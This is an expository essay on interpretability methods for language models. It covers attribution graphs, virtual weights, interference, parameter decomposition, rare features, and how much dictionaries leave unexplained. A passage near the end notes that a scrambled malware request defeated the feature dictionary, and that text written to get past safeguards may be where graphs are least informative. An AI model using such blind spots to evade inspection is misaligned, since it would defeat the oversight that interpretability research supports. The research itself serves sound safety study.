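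The experiment would also have to check the explanations, because an annotator could save time by copying old ones. The Dallas-type question whose graph had no intermediate place would be a good test, since an annotator that had just seen 97 graphs with an intermediate place might wrongly add one. Researchers could include more prompts with familiar wording but a different mechanism, and count how often the annotator reports the usual mechanism.

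Reusing feature descriptions could eliminate most of the calls in Patel and colleagues' pipeline. A graph with 585 features needs 585 calls to describe them and about 13 to group them. If 90% of the features already had descriptions, roughly 527 of the 598 calls would be unnecessary. However, the annotator has the prompt when it describes a feature and may use it to resolve unclear cases, so a description written for one prompt might fit another less well.

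A store of past mechanisms also takes time to read. If it were 10,000 tokens long and the annotator received it with each of the 13 grouping calls, it would add 130,000 tokens to the 728,000 that the pipeline already reads for a graph of this size. Searching the store for a few relevant entries would add fewer tokens, but the search would have to select the right mechanism before the annotator had recognised it.

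### Testing a recognised mechanism

Even if two graphs match perfectly, the original model might use a different mechanism on the new prompt, so the shared mechanism is only a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues ablated the features in 20 graphs one at a time and compared the effects on later features with those implied by the graphs. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. That is high enough to make a match worth testing, but too low to accept it without a test.

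Interventions also show when a group's name is misleading. In the 2026 revision of the probe-prompting work, Birardi and Paulo tested supernodes with swaps like the one that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt. In one swap, amplifying features for Michigan and "say Lansing" on a prompt about Colorado Springs led the model to name Lansing instead of Denver. But on a prompt about the founder of the company that makes Windows, activating the "company" features from an Oculus prompt made the model favour "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. The features labelled "company" apparently represented the product.

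Swaps like these often failed, even on questions that suit the method. Each prompt asked the same question in the same words, but across all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, activating the target's city, state and capital features produced the target capital somewhere in the continuation only 31.5% of the time. Leaving out the city features raised this to 43.6%. Random sets of features succeeded in 0.2% of pairs, so the chosen features do carry relevant information.

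A swap can fail because the intervention is too weak, even when the analyst has identified the mechanism correctly. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing a "say _A" supernode in the acronym prompt had little effect until they made the intervention five times stronger. That supernode contained only one feature, while a similar supernode for D contained six.

A test takes little compute, because each intervention needs only one forward pass through the model. Testing six supernodes at three strengths, with 17 choices of where the intervention stops, takes 306 passes. Building a full graph for a 20-token prompt takes thousands of backward passes, each of which uses more compute than a forward pass. Most of the human effort goes into deciding what the mechanism predicts and whether the result matches.

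Recognising a mechanism could reduce both kinds of work, because the earlier prompt supplies the prediction and the settings. With one strength and one choice of layers, the same test takes six passes. Fixing the settings in advance also makes the test stricter than that of Ameisen and colleagues, who usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. But the earlier settings may not work on the new prompt. When Birardi and Paulo searched for a better strength for pairs that had failed, the best value varied from pair to pair, with successes clustered around amplification factors of 2.4 and 6.9.

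That search raised the labelled features' success rate for US states from 31% to 43%, while the rate for random features stayed below 1%. On questions about company founders, the rate rose from 23.5% to 25.8% for the labelled features and from 1.5% to 7.6% for random ones. A team that searches for settings on each new prompt therefore has to run the same search on random features, which at least doubles the number of passes.

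## Joining single-prompt graphs into prompt-independent connections

A team that recognises a mechanism still has to test it on each prompt. It could avoid much of that work if it knew which connections between features hold for every prompt. Every attribution graph already contains some of these connections.

Each connection in a graph combines routes through attention heads with a direct route through the residual stream at a single token position. The contribution through attention heads depends on the attention patterns, which vary with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the virtual weight.

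### The virtual weight between two features

Suppose a source feature i is in layer 2 and a target feature j is in layer 5. The CLT gives the source a separate decoder for each layer from layer 2 onwards. Each decoder is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by the source's activation aᵢ gives what the source adds to the residual stream at that layer. The target reads the residual stream using the weights in its encoder, eⱼ.

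The target reads the stream before the MLP block in layer 5 adds its output, so it can only pick up what the source wrote in layers 2, 3 and 4. The source's total contribution is therefore aᵢ × (d₂ + d₃ + d₄), where d₂, d₃ and d₄ are the three decoders. The target then takes the inner product of this total with its encoder, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

aᵢ × [(d₂ + d₃ + d₄) · eⱼ]

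The expression in square brackets is the virtual weight, Vᵢⱼ. As an invented example, suppose the three decoders add up to (1.5, 1) and the encoder is (0.4, −0.2). The virtual weight is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The source adds 1.2 to the target's input on a prompt where its activation is 3, and 2.4 on a prompt where its activation is 6.

No activation appears inside the brackets, so researchers can calculate every virtual weight from the dictionary before tracing any prompts. Reading more graphs doesn't make these numbers more accurate, but researchers still need prompts to find out which connections the model uses.

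### Large weights between unrelated features

Every feature has a virtual weight to every feature in a later layer. The 30-million-feature dictionary of Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has around 400 trillion virtual weights, and most of them must connect unrelated features.

These weights would be zero if the features' directions were all at right angles to each other. But there are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so their directions overlap, and each overlap produces a connection. Researchers call this interference.

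Interference can be large because there are so many pairs of features. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, where 1 means they are identical. Among 10 million random directions, however, the one closest to a given feature would overlap with it by about 0.08. Real features aren't random directions, but the calculation shows how a feature's largest virtual weights could be accidents.

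Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in their 18-layer test model when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some of these weights connected it to a similar feature and one for "Ultimate frisbee", but many of the other connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games.

They then took 1,000 features that appear in addition graphs and checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this sample. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

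### Weighting connections by how often the model uses them

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated in earlier work on transcoders, is

ERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢ × 1(aⱼ > 0)]

Here E is the average over many tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is close to a global graph made by averaging each connection within a token position across single-prompt attribution graphs for a large body of text, leaving out attention.

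Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ]

The table gives an invented example with two possible sources for the same target.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Virtual weight to target | TWERA |
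|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Source A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Source B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

For source A, the products of the two activations are 6, 0, 2 and 0, which average 2. The target's average activation is 1, so TWERA is 0.1 × 2 / 1 = 0.2. For source B, every product is zero, so TWERA is 0 even though B's connection is fifty times as strong as A's.

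When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. The similar feature and "Ultimate frisbee" stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

The filter gives some extremely small virtual weights high scores because their features are often active together. Its ranking therefore partly reflects which topics occur together in text.

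TWERA also misses inhibition. If source B's virtual weight were −5, B would lower the target's input by 20 on tokens 2 and 4 and might be the only reason the target is inactive there, but B's score would still be zero.

In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and hallucinations can depend on whether that suppression happens. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the less often the two are active together, so a filter based on how often this happens is most likely to discard the most effective inhibitory connections.

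### The addition circuit

Ameisen and colleagues describe their most complete global circuit for the addition of two numbers. They gave the models prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=", covering all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features with about 4 million possible connections, compared with nearly 50 trillion in the largest dictionary for that model.

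The features fall into a few types. Operand features respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as ending in 6 or being close to 59. Lookup features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features respond to a property of the result, such as ending in 5 or being near 92.

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and their results combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2. They warn against reading too much into the exact wrong answers.

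The lookup step is necessary because of how features work. Before the threshold applies, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

Suppose a feature is active whenever the sum is 5. Both inputs on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too, and the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features that detect particular combinations, which later features can group.

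In the virtual weights, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8, and so on. The graph for 36 + 59 includes the 6 + 9 connection but not the 7 + 8 connection, because the 7 + 8 feature isn't active. Someone who knows the global connections could predict much of the graph for 37 + 58 before building it. Ameisen and colleagues judged most of the connections in the addition circuit to be interpretable.

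Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on every possible prompt. When they had only ordinary text examples, they mislabelled some of these features.

The layout of the prompts also helps, because once attention has brought information about both numbers to the equals sign, the lookup and sum steps can take place at that position, where virtual weights apply. The researchers removed most of the interference by selecting single features, and they kept inhibitory connections because they didn't require each pair of features to be active together.

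A team could try the same approach on open text by selecting features that are active on one subject, such as medical advice. But the team could only sample the possible prompts, so it would miss rare features and would have to label the others from excerpts. More of the computation would also depend on moving information between positions. Ameisen and colleagues expect dozens of slightly different refusal features to be much harder to tell apart than features for addition.

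They report one success outside arithmetic. In Haiku, the features for harmful requests receive global input from features for many specific kinds of harm. This shows only what feeds into one group of features, not a whole circuit. They mostly found global connections "rather difficult to understand".

### How many connections remain after filtering

Interference is easier to study in a model small enough to test its connections one at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) began with artificial networks whose correct connections they knew. In one, they compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. Real and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

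Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a connection's observed weight and its ideal weight, which is known only in a toy model. Under the other, a connection is real if removing it makes the network's predictions worse, and interference otherwise. The second definition also works for real models, but testing every pair of features in a large one would take far too much computing.

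Olah and colleagues compared ERA, TWERA and other scores that take little compute with the results of removing connections. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect they kept than by how many real connections they found. They call the work very preliminary, but suspect interference is the main bottleneck for global analysis.

An explanation may need to include interference connections. They are part of the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference can probably be ignored when checking a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced. A global account without it might describe the model well on ordinary text but fail to predict some of its mistakes.

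Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) moved from toy networks to a language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then wrote out all of the connections, about 331 million, between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including those that set the attention patterns.

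They scored each connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a sample of connections, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when they remove the connection.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to follow "IN" with "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions". The sequence "INutions" never occurs in the training data, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Ranking connections by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

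Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective connections from the whole model:

| Share of connections kept | Approximate number | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.01 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token falls by about 1% on average. Most connections are therefore unnecessary, but the remaining ones still far outnumber the model's original parameters.

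Better filtering is unlikely to change this much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million connections. Even for a single-layer model, a person spending one second on each would need more than 2,200 hours to look at them all.

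They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for a global account. More progress would probably come from describing the model in different units. For example, if the model uses groups of tokens, such as those that end words, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

Other researchers make connections sparse during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. According to Turner and colleagues, this makes the models easier to interpret but less capable. Drori replicated the work and found that the models' small circuits can misrepresent how they compute their answers. The approach requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain one that is already in use. Turner and colleagues mention a variant that could explain an existing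 model, in which researchers train a CLT so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones.

### Connections that run through attention

Virtual weights only describe what happens at one token position. If two features are active at different positions, all the direct influence between them runs through attention.

Even at a single position, the direct connections can be misleading on their own. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct connections come from positions in the text, which suggests that it responds to where a token is. But input from positions also arrives through attention, and the two largely cancel. Attention gives line breaks and other blank space similar amounts of input, but the feature stays inactive on the other blank-space tokens because they have strong negative connections to it.

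Researchers could in principle calculate a virtual weight for every route through the attention heads, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between features. With 8 heads per layer, information can cross each layer in 9 ways, through any of the heads or straight along the residual stream, so there are about 3.5 billion routes across 10 layers. Researchers would also need to know what each head attends to and when. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this also limits the earlier transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues and of Ge and colleagues. Both groups studied connections that hold for any input as well as graphs for single prompts, but they too took the attention patterns from each prompt.

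Kamath and colleagues explain attention patterns through pairs of features. A head decides how much to attend from one position (the query) to another (the key) by calculating a score from the residual stream at both. If features describe the residual stream at each position, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ aᵢaⱼ (vᵢ · Wvⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Feature i is active at the query position and feature j at the key position. Their directions are vᵢ and vⱼ, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, apart from adjustments that many models make for the distance between tokens. It is therefore the attention counterpart of a virtual weight in the residual stream.

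In one case study, Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. In the first group, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the attention score, while pairing it with "red" lowers it. When Kamath and colleagues replaced yellow features with red ones in the inputs that set these heads' attention, the answer changed from yes to no.

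The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour or the sum first and then compare it with the statement. This is good evidence that the heads check consistency in more than one setting, although Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

A table of feature pairs still wouldn't predict the attention pattern, because a head attends less to a high-scoring position if another position scores higher. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibition that keeps a score low. Heads also compensate for one another. In a prompt about an Aunt Sally, the researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads to change the answer, but on fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from adjusting.

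The method also has a drawback for global accounts. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer so that each connection crosses only one layer of attention. This avoids the billions of routes and gives the connections through attention prompt-independent weights. But autoencoders don't replace the MLP blocks as transcoders do, so the connections through those blocks are no longer linear or prompt-independent, and may hold only near the prompt that the researchers traced. They tried two alternatives that keep the transcoders, but these left more of the computation in error nodes.

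### Starting from the weights

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so any units that researchers extract from them are prompt-independent from the start. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components, and the model should need only a few of these on any one input.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed for each input, and that each be simple. In practice, the simplest component of a weight matrix has one read direction and one write direction. It measures how much of the read direction is present in its input and adds a proportional amount of the write direction to its output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds to this definition a function that determines from the context whether the component matters at a given token.

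These requirements alone would allow a useless decomposition with one component for each training example. Each component would give the right output on its own example and be marked as unimportant on all the others. The decomposition would need only one component per input, but it would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the model works.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) rules out the lookup table with a stricter test. It must be possible to remove the components marked as unimportant on an input, fully or partially and in any combination, without changing the output. The lookup table fails because leaving in some of the components for other examples would corrupt the answer. During training, one procedure removes components at random, and a second, the adversary, searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

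This test helps show whether explanations of single prompts can be combined. Suppose one set of components explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second. If the decomposition passes the test, a model made from both sets should still give approximately the right answer to each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep combining explanations this way, moving from single prompts to narrow tasks and eventually to the whole model. Attribution graphs built from transcoder features are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

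Earlier work had mostly used toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 components in total and needed an average of 205 of them per token.

They also repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available. The number of components active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. An accumulation curve for these components would therefore level off at a number that depends on the model, while a curve for transcoder features may level off only because the dictionary has no more features to add.

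One test of how much recurs between prompts compared "The princess lost her crown" with "The prince lost his crown". The graph for predicting "her" has 150 components and the graph for "his" has 160. They share 95 components at the same positions, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.44. The shared components include a path from the verb "lost" to the prediction of a pronoun, but the path that carries "female" from "princess" appears only in the graph for "her".

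This overlap was measured on a single pair of nearly identical sentences, with no unrelated prompt for comparison. Part of it may come from components that matter on almost any prompt, since two components that make the model attend to recent tokens matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens.

Each of those two components is spread over several attention heads, and removing their interaction weakens attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to those tokens. Researchers can calculate the strength of such an interaction almost entirely from the weights, so parameter decomposition can describe attention and MLP blocks with the same kind of unit.

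The princess prompt also gives a reason to distrust small circuits that transfer well. Without the adversary, Bushnaq and colleagues could reduce the graph to six components. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586, and also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". But when the adversary chose which of the other components to leave in, the probability of "her" on the princess prompt fell below 0.0005. With the 150-component graph, it fell only to 0.443. The six components can produce the answer, but they don't include the components that suppress competing predictions.

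It is still unclear whether the full decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary to search for combinations of supposedly unimportant components that change the output. They measured the change as the KL divergence from the original model's output probabilities, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations completely change the output. The researchers don't think a decomposition has to withstand every combination, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

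The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. When run with only the components marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did roughly a tenth of the way through training.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a global list of components, but they use gradients to calculate the connections between components one prompt at a time. They have only begun to study how components combine inside the MLP neurons, which respond nonlinearly. Multiplying the components together along the residual stream would give prompt-independent connections, but Turner and colleagues expect those to contain interference too.

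## Rare features and computation that few prompts use

Global connections are easiest to find where many prompts use the same features, as addition problems do. A global account also has to cover computation that only a few prompts use, which may be a large part of the model. If so, a team could recognise most of the features it meets and still be unable to explain most prompts completely.

### How far the common features go

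Suppose a model has a million features and uses each in proportion to 1/rank, so that the tenth most common feature is used a tenth as often as the most common one. The n most common features then account for a share H(n)/H(1,000,000) of all uses, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The most common 10% of features account for 12.09/14.39, or 84%, of all uses.

A team that has labelled those 100,000 features will recognise 84 of the 100 features in an average graph. But if the features in a graph are drawn independently, the chance that the team has labelled all 100 is 0.84^100, or about 3 in 100 million. To have an even chance of recognising all 100, the team would have to label about 905,000 of the million features, which would cover 99.3% of feature uses (0.993^100 is about 0.5).

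The result depends heavily on how skewed the use is. The earlier example with β = 0.9 corresponds to use proportional to 1/rank^1.11. There, the most common 10% cover 93% of uses but fully cover only about one prompt in 2,000. With β = 0.5, which corresponds to 1/rank², they miss only about 5 uses in a million and fully cover nearly every prompt.

It also assumes that rare features occur independently of one another, which is unrealistic. Rare features cluster by subject, so a prompt about medieval falconry may need dozens of them and a prompt about the weather may need none. Suppose each prompt involves 100 feature uses. Four prompts in five use only common features, and in the fifth, 80 of the 100 uses are of rare features. The common features still cover 84% of all uses, but the team can explain 80% of prompts completely and almost nothing of the rest.

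Real text presumably lies between these extremes. A team could find out where by counting the graphs that contain only familiar features, which takes only a lookup. Many explanations don't need complete coverage, because the team could ignore unfamiliar features that have little influence on the answer.

### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Researchers can't label a rare feature that their dictionary doesn't contain. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, producing dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in a lot of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

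To look for a feature for a concept, researchers gave the model the concept's name and took the five most active features on the last token. A language model described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the feature dictionary's training data.

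Common concepts nearly always had their own feature, while the rarest usually had none. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead by this test, which left about 12 million live ones, so a concept had an even chance of a feature in that dictionary if it appeared slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

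Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If the dictionary must also see each concept a fixed number of times, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. For a billion live features, both would be about 83 times those of the largest dictionary, so training would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. (This assumes that the share of dead features stays the same, and better training might reduce it.)

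A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to pick out New York City. The researchers couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training data or in Sonnet's mattered, because the two were so similar.

Larger dictionaries find new concepts. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. But some of the extra capacity goes to feature splitting. For example, the one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became 2 in the next and 11 in the largest. Haiku's 30-million-feature CLT, from the following year, is no larger than the largest of these dictionaries and has to cover every layer of the model instead of one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are still too small to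 have a feature for every concept the model might know.

### Why use might follow a power law

Templeton and colleagues counted how often concepts appear in text, which is only a proxy for how often a model uses its features. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of feature use, developed to explain neural scaling laws. These laws describe how a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its size and of the amount of training data.

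"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes that a model's abilities consist of separate pieces, called quanta, such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a numerical sequence. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. The k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is a positive number.

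Suppose each quantum reduces the error by the same amount wherever it helps. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has avoidable error proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

Σ (k > n) 1/k^(1+s) ≈ (1/s) × 1/n^s

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the error falls as 1/size^s, which is the form researchers observe. The curve is smooth because it averages over many small, sudden gains.

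The frequencies can also be inferred from the error curve. Across six models in the Pythia series, the error fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies that use falls as 1/k^1.083. Michaud and colleagues tried to check this by finding the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect each prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar results, reasoning that the model probably uses the same mechanism for them. Many groups were coherent, including one for continuing numerical sequences.

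Between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, size fell in proportion to 1/rank^1.24. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with 1.083 but doesn't confirm it.

If quanta are the units a team has to explain, we can use these exponents to predict the accumulation curve. By the relation behind Heaps' law, an exponent of 1.083 gives a β of about 0.92, and 1.24 gives about 0.81. An error of 0.2 either way in the 1.24 exponent would put β between 0.69 and 0.96. All these values are well above the 0.5 that would fit the IOI prompts, as expected for varied text.

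The uncertainty matters greatly for a global account. To halve the share of uses missing from the catalogue, a team would have to make it about 18 times as long if the exponent is 1.24, and over 4,000 times as long if the exponent is 1.083.

The measurement is also biased, because a sample of 10,000 tokens contains few examples of anything rare, and keeping only confident predictions excludes abilities that the small model had barely learned. The grouping assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, but Michaud and colleagues found that most predictions improve at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

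Later tests support parts of the theory. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 simple logical tasks that differed in frequency. The network learned each task suddenly, while the average error fell smoothly. It generally learned the frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and the time of learning. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

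When one task builds on another, frequency doesn't fully determine which one a network learns first. Minniti and colleagues varied how often a composite task appeared in the training data relative to the simpler task inside it. When the two were about equally frequent, the network learned the simpler task first, and its progress was consistent with building the composite on that task. When the composite was five times as frequent, the network mostly learned the composite first, apparently by a direct shortcut.

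Understanding the simpler task makes the composite task easier to explain only if the network reuses the simpler task's computation for the composite. The toy result suggests that models may build rare abilities from common parts, but this may not hold for large language models.

The scaling laws are weak evidence for the quantization model, because other accounts also predict them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measurable properties of text, including how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, to predict how error falls with more data. It doesn't need to assume separate skills. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from the statistics of language. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model, to motivate a formula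 for models with limited training data.

### How much a graph leaves to error nodes

Error nodes hold whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Two scores measure how much a graph depends on these nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the answer. Replacement is the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the answer entirely through features.

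Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of their 18-layer model. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because a path has to avoid error nodes at every step. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a two-step path has a 64% chance of avoiding error nodes and a four-step path 41%. The average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. Most of the CLT's advantage therefore seems to come from its shorter paths. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also suggests this.

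Pruning reduces both scores, because influence from the removed nodes then counts as error. In the graphs for one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The 55-node version is the default, so even someone who understood every node in it would be missing 30% of the weighted input. The diagrams people draw from pruned graphs leave out more, including necessary but uninteresting features such as one for "this is a math problem", so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them.

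Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues point out that the term refers to several quantities that can't be compared with each other. The table includes some of the figures they collected.

| What is measured | Model and dictionary | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations at one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet, 34 million features | up to 35% |
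| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 21.7% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 18-layer model, 10 million features | about 11.5% |
| Weighted input to nodes | 18-layer model, 10 million features | 20% |
| Influence along whole paths | 18-layer model, 10 million features | 39% |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | about 75% |

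Haiku's dictionary is three times the size of the 18-layer model's but has nearly twice the reconstruction error. A more capable model probably has more to capture, so a dictionary of a given size leaves out more of it.

The reconstruction figures don't measure how much of the model's behaviour is missing, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who split the activation for a concept into two parts. One part lay along a few directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping everything else had this effect in only 5%. A dictionary that captured 90% of the variance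 could therefore, in principle, miss the part that most affects the model's answers.

Conversely, a dictionary in work by Braun and colleagues (2024) used 593 features to represent a direction with very high variance that had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token.

Averages also don't show which prompts a dictionary fails badly on. One is the scrambled malware request mentioned earlier, which asked for an office macro to search for and extract passwords. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but because of error nodes, the graph didn't show what had activated them. Ameisen and colleagues think the dictionary failed because the text was so unlike its training data. People trying to get past a model's safeguards write strange text on purpose, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that matter most for safety.

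### Whether the remainder has structure

If the remainder consisted only of concepts that the dictionary hadn't learned yet, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Shi and colleagues give the curve that they fitted for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where w is the number of features:

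share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708/w^0.317

The formula gives 31% for 16,000 features, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. Adding features would help less and less, and about 18.6% would remain no matter how large the dictionary grew. That limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, and a different kind of dictionary might get below it.

Engels and colleagues found that linear regression on the original activations can partly predict these errors. Depending on the dictionary, their regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, averaged over its dimensions. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

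They divided the error into a part that regression could predict and a part that it couldn't. At a fixed level of sparsity in the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, so the improvement came from a smaller predictable part. They infer that the predictable part contains the features the dictionary hasn't learned yet. New dictionaries trained on the unpredictable part had less accurate reconstructions and less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

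Shi and colleagues caution that predicting an error with a regression doesn't mean understanding it, because the regression may not reveal any feature a person could name. They list other possible sources of error, such as a dense component of the activations that no small set of features can represent, or a quantity that lies along a curve, which a dictionary can only approximate with many separate directions. Some of the error comes from the training method, which tends to make the activations of correctly identified features too small. These results are for autoencoders at single layers, and the error nodes of a CLT may differ.

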